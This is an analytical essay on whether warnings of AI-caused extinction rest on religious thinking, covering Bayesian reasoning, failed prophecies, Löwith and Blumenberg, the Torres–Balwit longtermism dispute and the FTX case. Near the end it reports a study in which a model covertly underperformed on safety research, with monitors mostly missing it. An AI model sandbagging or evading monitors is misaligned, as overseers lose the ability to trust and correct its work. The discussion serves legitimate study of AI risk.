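Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the belief lacks support, and the belief could still be true by luck. Parallels with religion, and documents such as Huxley's note of 1951, bear on the first premise but don't support the third. A critic can establish the third premise only by examining the believers' reasons, which calling something a religion seemed to make unnecessary.

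The argument also has to cite a different motive when it targets fears rather than hopes, because many people want to live forever but hardly anyone wants a machine to kill them. Cegłowski supplied one when he said that the technology industry was full of rich men who think they are Batman. It is flattering to believe that the world is in peril and that you are one of the few who can save it. Cegłowski offered only impressions, so psychologists would have to determine whether the flattery is enough to produce the belief by itself.

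Some defenders of the warnings concede part of this. In one online discussion among rationalists, a participant called psychological critiques of AI risk very weak, but granted that they may be relevant where the case depends on the judgement of the people presenting it. The participant thought them most relevant to whether those people had looked for arguments against their own position. This distinction is sensible, because a reader who accepts someone's estimate that catastrophe is 20% likely is trusting that person's judgement, whereas anyone can check a proof, whatever its author's motives.

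An example with invented numbers shows how much discrediting a source should change a listener's belief. Suppose she starts out thinking that a claim about AI has a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. To account for new evidence, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

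Now an enthusiast tells her that the claim is true. If he would have said so whether or not it was true, just as the stopped clock would have shown ten to four at any hour, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 19. She then finds independent evidence, such as an experiment by people with no stake in the result, that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 4 to 19, and the probability rises from 5% to about 17%.

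Suppose instead that she had at first trusted the enthusiast and given his word a ratio of 3. Together with the experiment, that would have raised her odds to 12 to 19, or about 39%. When she learns about his motives, she should go back to 17%. She should not go back to 5%, because his motives have no bearing on the experiment, or below 5%, because testimony that carries no information is not evidence against what it asserts.

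In practice, a wish rarely controls someone's beliefs completely, so the likelihood ratio for an enthusiast's testimony will often be somewhat above 1. Enthusiasts also choose which evidence to pass on. Evidence that looks four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false may be much weaker if they left out the experiments that failed. MIRI holds that an argument is useful only if it is more likely to work when its conclusion is true, which amounts to requiring a likelihood ratio above 1. But MIRI also says that predictions about advanced AI are hard to test and that work on existential risk has to rely heavily on abstract argument. A case that depends more on such argument also depends more on somebody's judgement, which gives an outsider more reason to ask about motives.

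### Two hundred failed prophecies

The resemblance can also count against the warnings for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. If a warning about AI is one more prediction of the same kind, its base rate (the share of such predictions that come true) is very low.

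None of the predictions so far has come true, but that doesn't make the next one certain to fail. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With 200 failures, that gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of success, or about half of one per cent. Someone who started there would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach even odds. That is a demanding requirement, but good evidence can meet it. A critic who has already used the record to lower the starting probability can't count it again against each new argument for the warnings.

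The record of failed doomsday predictions is much less informative about extinction than about other kinds of doom. When a preacher announces that Christ will return on a certain day, people are around afterwards to see whether he was right. But if a prediction of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to add it to the record. Suppose forecasters on a thousand planets warn of extinction, and on half of those planets they are right. Historians on the 500 surviving planets would see only false alarms, just as historians on Earth do. Survivors would find the same record whether such forecasters were usually wrong or often right. The record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though this doesn't make any particular warning more likely to be true. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from the bare fact that they have survived.

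It is also unclear which predictions belong on the list. Warnings about nuclear war and climate change share the features that critics point to in AI warnings, including urgency, human guilt and a ruined Earth, and they attract the same accusation. Moynihan notes in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that enemies of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics. In *Contested Modernity*, Griffioen (2020) quotes the Dutch populist party leader Thierry Baudet calling concern about the climate a "masochist heresy" and a secularised belief in the Flood. Baudet reasons in the same way as Thelot, but most people who are comfortable with Thelot's conclusion would reject Baudet's. They would be right to, because temperature measurements show that the planet is warming.

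If the comparison includes these warnings, not all of its predictions failed. Climate scientists predicted warming and it came. The warnings about nuclear war were mostly about what would happen if one broke out, and nobody has refuted them. A fair list would also include secular predictions that failed, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. It would also have to account for warnings that people acted on. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy the ozone layer, governments later restricted the gases, and the worst did not happen. The base rate for this mixed group is unknown, but it is surely higher than 1 in 202.

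Cegłowski opened his Idle Words talk with a warning he considered legitimate. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, so they did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski said they could be confident because they understood nuclear reactions well, whereas he thought our understanding of the mind was still at the stage of alchemy. This is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that superintelligence would be fatal, but also anyone who claims to know that it would be safe, since nobody has shown its safety with a calculation like the one at Los Alamos.

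### An inheritance from Christianity?

Historians argued at length about whether religious ancestry discredits an idea well before anyone applied the question to AI. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is Christian hope in secular form. He held that the ancient Greeks thought history moved in cycles, and that Jews and Christians were the first to see it as a single story heading towards a final fulfilment. In his view, thinkers such as Condorcet, Hegel and Marx kept this story but removed God from it. Many readers took Löwith to have shown that modern thought relied on ideas it had taken illegitimately from religion.

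Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, set out to defend modernity against this in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (Blumenberg, 1983), first published in German in 1966. He objects that progress comes from within history, through what people do, whereas God brings about the Last Judgement from outside. For most of the Christian era, believers also feared the end more than they hoped for it, which would hardly have encouraged them to build a better world. Blumenberg traces the idea of progress to two experiences of the seventeenth century. Scientists found that by working together methodically they could go beyond Aristotle, and writers and artists stopped treating ancient works as models that nobody could equal.

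Blumenberg still had to explain why Hegel and Marx sound so much like prophets. He argued that Christianity had taught Europeans to ask for the meaning of history as a whole. When they lost confidence in the Christian answer, they kept asking the question and stretched the modest idea of progress to answer it. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", meaning that a new idea takes the place an old one has left empty. He thought the modest idea was sound, but that using it this way had given it a bad reputation.

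Löwith's defenders think Blumenberg won too easily. Griffioen argues that Blumenberg attacked a straw man, because Löwith never held that a religious origin alone discredits an idea. Blumenberg had also required anyone who says modern thinkers took an idea from Christianity to identify the idea, prove that it rightfully belonged to Christianity and show that the taking was one-sided. Löwith complained that nobody could meet those conditions. If Griffioen is right, the two men at least agreed that tracing an idea to Christianity doesn't refute it.

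The AGI movement is a mixed case on Blumenberg's terms. Its members expect to reach paradise by engineering, which fits his account of progress. But the Singularity would be a sudden break, closer to an intervention from outside history than anything in Condorcet.

Moynihan, whose phrase about a secularised doctrine of salvation Torres borrowed in 2021, uses Blumenberg to reach a more moderate conclusion than Torres does. He finds the Christian echoes in debates about AGI undeniable, and he thinks they call for vigilance because people raised in a culture shaped by monotheism will be tempted to stretch reasonable ideas about AI until they satisfy old religious needs. His main example is the expectation that a superintelligence with the right values would settle every disagreement and bring history to a perfect end. Moynihan rejects it because he thinks people can improve their values only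 by continuing to revise them, and he wants to make the world "survivable rather than solved". But he considers the risks from AI "very real" and says the religious echoes are no evidence against them. He also suspects that he stretched ideas in this way himself at the end of a 2020 book.

This is a better use of the comparison than either Cegłowski's or Thelot's, because it helps readers see which claims need scrutiny. The claim that a well-designed powerful AI would bring history to its proper end assumes that history has a goal, so a reader who notices the resemblance to religion has good reason to ask what else supports the claim. The claim that a powerful AI could escape human control doesn't depend on that assumption.

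Moynihan's 2020 book also argued that extinction and apocalypse are nearly opposite ideas, because justice triumphs in an apocalypse, while extinction leaves a universe with no one in it to care about justice. Torres reached a related conclusion in *Human Extinction* (2023), a long history of the subject. Torres argues that some ancient thinkers could imagine humanity disappearing, but that Christianity made the idea almost unthinkable for many centuries because Christians believed that people have immortal souls and an indispensable part in God's plan. The idea returned in the nineteenth century, as faith declined among educated people and physicists realised that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable.

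That history fits part of Torres's charge quite well. If secularisation took away the hope of heaven and made extinction thinkable at about the same time, some atheists might well have looked for a new heaven, as Torres says the transhumanists did. Blumenberg would call this reoccupation. The history fits much less well with Torres's description of the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists as a clash of eschatologies. According to Torres, people could take human extinction seriously only after they had stopped believing the Christian story about the end of the world. A doomer who fears that AI will kill everyone, with no judgement and no life to come, fears something that Christian eschatology ruled out.

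Torres can reply that many doomers hold a religious hope alongside a secular fear, and that they would most mourn the loss of a posthuman future among the stars. This is probably true of some of them, including many longtermists. But this reply makes the charge depend on why a particular person minds extinction, and someone can mind it just because they don't want everyone now alive to die.

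## Do the warnings about AI depend on the promised paradise?

The warning that AI might kill everyone is a claim about probability. Longtermists usually add a claim about value, that extinction would be uniquely terrible because of all the future lives it would prevent. Torres's critics say that Torres ties these two claims to a particular paradise that many longtermists don't believe in.

### What longtermists say they want

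Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021) is a long Effective Altruism Forum post replying to Torres's essays in Current Affairs and Aeon. Balwit worked at Bostrom's institute, which Torres called a conflict of interest. Her main complaint is that Torres mistakes one vision of the future, in which digital posthumans spread across the galaxies, for the aim of longtermism itself. She writes that longtermists agree much more about what they want to avoid than about what they want to achieve. Some would be happy with a billion years of peaceful, healthy life on Earth, and in her experience transhumanism is a fringe view among them. Besides extinction, they want to avoid "lock-in", decisions that later generations can't easily reverse. Her example is a totalitarian state whose surveillance is so effective that nobody can ever escape it.

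Balwit reads Torres's evidence about humanity's "potential" in this light. Bostrom warned against the "permanent foreclosure of any possibility" of transforming human nature, and Ord against "forever preserving humanity as it is now". Balwit thinks both men want to keep an option open without saying that anyone must take it. Ord also proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. Torres considers this one of the silliest ideas they have come across.

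Balwit also accuses Torres of selective quotation. Torres quoted Bostrom as writing that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Bostrom's sentence, from a 2003 paper, begins "For standard utilitarians". Without those words, a statement about what one moral theory implies reads as Bostrom's own instruction to everybody. In *A Harmful Idea*, a line-by-line answer posted on LessWrong in January 2022, Torres doesn't dispute the omission but replies that their target was the view Bostrom set out, whether or not he holds it, and that the case for longtermism depends on utilitarianism. That is a fair description of the target, but readers of the Aeon essay needed the missing words to know that Torres was criticizing a view Bostrom might not hold.

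Torres's argument about the definition of existential risk is stronger. They imagine a humanity that gives up dangerous new technology and lives contentedly in small green communities, where everyone owns a kitten and watches the sunset, for the rest of the Earth's history. Bostrom would have to call this an existential catastrophe, because he counts permanent stagnation as one. By stagnation he means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is nearly all the control over nature that is physically possible. As Torres points out, Bostrom's definition puts 800 million years of good lives at roughly our level of technology in the same category as a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve.

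Balwit's version of longtermism need not have this result. If the villagers could change their minds at any time, they have locked nothing in. So the objection works against Bostrom's definition but not hers, and Torres says the target was always Bostrom and a few others. In the same reply, Torres calls themself a "longtermist" of a different sort, but later explains why they are not one. The dispute over the kittens matters less to warnings about AI than it seems, because killing everyone is a catastrophe on either definition.

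### Whose extinction?

In *A Tale of Two Extinctions* (Truthdig, 2025), Torres argues that the people giving the warnings use "extinction" in a special sense. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors such as posthumans or superintelligent AIs. The public hears a warning about the first, but according to Torres, people in Silicon Valley mean the second and would accept or even welcome terminal extinction once suitable successors existed. Torres acknowledges that many of them, including Ord, never say that humans should die out, and calls their position "extinction neutralism". But Torres thinks this position would still lead to human extinction in practice, because posthumans would have better uses for the resources that humans consume.

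Torres's main example is Yudkowsky. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, from October 2025, discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. Torres says an honest title would have added "in the near future", because the pair want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. A 2024 report from MIRI, their organisation, is good evidence for this, since it says that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". Torres also quotes Yudkowsky telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he doesn't mind being replaced by a better organism, but is "concerned that the organism won't be better".

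This sounds close to the view of Daniel Faggella, an AI commentator who thinks the moral aim of AGI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Yudkowsky was speaking to Faggella when he made his remark about sacrificing humanity, but he was talking about a hypothetical choice, whereas Faggella recommends succession as a goal.

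Torres reads too much into another conversation. Yudkowsky wondered aloud whether people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park, and Torres presents this as indifference to our elimination. But in the same passage Yudkowsky defends the right of anyone now alive to say, "No, I just want eternal youth and no brain upgrades." He questions whether people should go on having unenhanced children. Many readers will find that repellent, and Torres objects with good reason to his comparing such children to "crippled" ones. But his proposal is about who should be born, which is consistent with Brennan's picture of a man who hates death.

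The distinction between the two kinds of extinction also doesn't quite capture what Yudkowsky fears. If a superintelligence killed everyone and survived, humanity would have left a successor, so this would not strictly be final extinction by Torres's definition. Yudkowsky would still regard it as a complete disaster, because everyone would be dead and he would consider the successor worthless.

Anyone deciding whether to support a halt to AI development now can ignore most of this disagreement, because the warning is about people alive today. The disagreement becomes important when somebody proposes to lift the halt, because MIRI would then want to build the systems if it thought them safe, and Torres would not.

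### Counting only the living

Torres's deepest disagreement with longtermists is about people who never get to exist. Balwit had asked readers to suppose that everyone alive was sterile. She wrote that this would be bad partly because would-be parents would be disappointed, but also because no one would be left to laugh at a joke or listen to music. Torres answered that nobody suffers from not having been born. Torres also imagined Joey, who hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, and Suzy, who invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If only total wellbeing matters, and the lives are equally good, Joey and Suzy have done equal harm, which Torres finds absurd.

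The expected benefit of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on whether future people count. Greaves and MacAskill consider reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million. Suppose that 100 trillion (10^14) people will live in the future if humanity survives. Multiplying that number by the reduction in risk gives an expected one million lives saved. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the expected number is 80.

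There could be 10^14 future people without any paradise. If humanity survived for a million years, 10 billion people a century would be enough to reach that total, with no posthumans or space colonies. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that longtermists expect far too many future people. *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025) summarises one of his reasons, which is that longtermists tend to forget that preventing one extinction leaves humanity exposed to others.

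Suppose, for illustration, that every century carries a 1 in 6 risk of extinction, which is Ord's figure for existential catastrophe of any kind in the next hundred years. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect only about five more, with some 50 billion people living in them. A longtermist can answer that the risk will fall once humanity gets through the present dangerous period. This may be true, but a common reason for expecting it is that a well-behaved superintelligence or settlements on other planets would protect us, which assumes part of the promised future.

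| People who count | Value of cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point | Value of cutting it by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, all now alive | 80 lives | 80 million lives |
| 50 billion, if the risk stays at 1 in 6 a century | 500 lives | 500 million lives |
| 10^14, over a million years on Earth | 1 million lives | 1 trillion lives |
| 10^45 digital people in the Milky Way | 10^37 lives | 10^43 lives |

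Torres attributes the last population figure to Greaves and MacAskill, and adds that consistent longtermists should use an infinite one, because some physicists have speculated about escaping into other universes. Any cut in risk, however tiny, would then have infinite value and outweigh everything else. Most people would take that as a reason to distrust the method.

The far future matters enormously to the case for small, speculative reductions in risk, but much less to the case for large ones. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, it can save 80 lives for $400,000. Counting only people alive today, a research programme that costs more than that to achieve the smaller cut should lose its funding to malaria nets. But reducing the risk from, say, 10% to 9% would save 80 million living people in expectation, which is more than die from all causes in a year. Someone who agrees with Torres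 about Suzy and expects nothing wonderful from AI would still have ample reason to want that reduction.

### Warnings from people who want no such future

Torres is appalled by Ord's hope for a transformed humanity among the stars, but also takes the risk of extinction seriously. Balwit notes that Torres's Aeon essay opens with a list of threats that includes AI, and that it says fears of extinction rest on "robust scientific conclusions". In the reply to Balwit, Torres puts the chance of human extinction at perhaps 15% to 25% per century and expects it to grow. This is close to Ord's 1 in 6, although Ord also counts catastrophes that leave survivors.

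Torres also agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about uncontrolled superintelligence. In the October 2025 Truthdig essay, Torres writes that it would probably annihilate everyone by default, perhaps as people destroy ant colonies when they build a road. Torres doubts that anyone is close to building it, but says that nobody could control it. Torres borrows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion. A system that keeps rewriting its own code would need a "perpetual safety device", which Yampolskiy thinks is just as impossible. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban.

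Thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion, but no known law rules out a stable, safe AI, so Yampolskiy's comparison is not a proof. Still, Torres's position shows that giving up the paradise can strengthen the case for stopping. Someone who expects superintelligence to end ageing and poverty must weigh the chance that everyone dies against that enormous benefit and the deaths a delay would allow. Without that expectation, there is much less to weigh against the risk.

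Even people who do hope for paradise can keep warning about AI after they lose that hope. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the same book, recalls a post that one of MIRI's founders published on April Fools' Day in 2022. The post was at most half joking, and it offered no hope of a happy ending. It announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human purposes.

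The fear is also common among people with no connection to these movements. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. Very few of them can be transhumanists, though some will have picked up the worry from people who are. The poll measured concern, not the reasons for it. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The term "intelligence explosion" has long been popular with Singularity enthusiasts, so the idea has clearly spread beyond them,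 in this case to a party that promises a different future.

All this shows that the warning about AI need not depend on the promised paradise. The warning could still be wrong, since many people can fear something that never happens.

Research on AI systems themselves is more useful for judging the warnings. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference, which was almost absent in an earlier model. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved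 teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal of those would arguably have been right. The result supports one premise of the warning, that a capable system can come out of training behaving in ways its developers neither intended nor noticed. It is not evidence that such a system would try to seize power or would succeed.

Surveys give a rough idea of how seriously experts take the possibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, the answers varied with the wording, and people who are good at building AI may be no better than others at predicting its effects. The survey also predates three years of very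 rapid progress. Individual forecasters deserve some suspicion too. Torres points out that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would arrive in 2021, and later that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. These predictions are a good reason not to rely on his confidence, but they don't affect the evidence from the OpenAI experiment.

### Does a large enough future justify any means?

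The promised future matters much more to Torres's claim that these beliefs are dangerous. The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* charges that some people in Silicon Valley insist a glorious end, such as the birth of an AI god, will justify nefarious means. Torres's best illustration comes from *Here Be Dragons* (2016), by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström wrote that a president who had taken Bostrom's reasoning to heart might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

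Germany has about 84 million people. If only people now alive count, removing a one-in-a-million risk saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so the attack is monstrous even judged only by the number of lives. If 10^14 future people count as well, it saves 100 million, which is more than the attack would kill. With Bostrom's much larger populations, the German deaths are negligible by comparison. The danger in this example therefore comes from the size of the imagined future, as Torres says, although the warning about AI does not depend on it.

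According to Balwit, Häggström resents Torres's use of the passage because it makes a supporter of longtermism look like an opponent. Torres did note that Häggström "perplexingly" speaks well of longtermism otherwise, so readers were not wholly misled. Balwit's better point is that longtermists were already discussing the problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. It arises when a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. She says Bostrom was one of the first in the movement to warn against simply following expected value.

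A longtermist president would also have a practical reason not to attack. Destroying Germany could start a wider nuclear war, and if that raised the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, the attack would add more risk than it removed. This answers the example but not the principle, because someone could always think of an atrocity with fewer side effects.

Balwit's other safeguard is moral uncertainty, which means giving weight to several moral theories because nobody knows which is right. MacAskill and Ord co-wrote a book about it. This safeguard works well if each theory has limited influence, like a party in a parliament. But if someone multiplies the stakes under each theory by their confidence in it, a theory that counts 10^45 people will outweigh the others even when that person thinks it is probably false. The safeguard therefore depends on a prior decision to limit how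 much large numbers count.

Balwit also appealed to longtermists' character, writing in December 2021 that they were "unusually careful not to cause harm". Eleven months later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's best-known donor and had set up a longtermist fund that MacAskill advised. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for a scheme that cost customers about $8 billion. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he had said he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it, and would keep playing, which would leave about a 1 in 840 chance of anything surviving ten rounds.

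The FTX fraud is the most serious evidence for the danger claim, because a man who reasoned about value without limits did great harm to living people. Nobody can say how far his reasoning caused the fraud. Customers' money also went on trading losses, property and political donations, and plenty of people have committed fraud on a similar scale without thinking about the far future. The case does show that good intentions and a page of warnings on a website are weak protection when one donor controls so much money.

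Beliefs about AI can also be dangerous without a promised paradise. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the building of superintelligence even if that takes military action, which Torres says could risk a thermonuclear war. Their argument doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Near-certainty that 8 billion people will otherwise die can make a risk of killing billions look acceptable, as the huge future population did in Häggström's example.

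The suspect in the April 2026 attack on Altman's home reportedly feared extinction, and there is no report that he was trying to bring about a utopia. When Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult", he was making the same kind of argument against people who fear AI that Torres makes against people who want to build it. But one attacker's actions are weak evidence about a fear that most Americans share, according to the Quinnipiac figures. In Truthdig, Torres describes a man who bombed a fertility clinic in California in 2025, killing himself and injuring four people. He believed that it is wrong to bring new people into a world of suffering. Torres is careful to say that most people who hold this belief reject violence and hope to persuade others by argument, and people who fear AI should be judged with the same caution.
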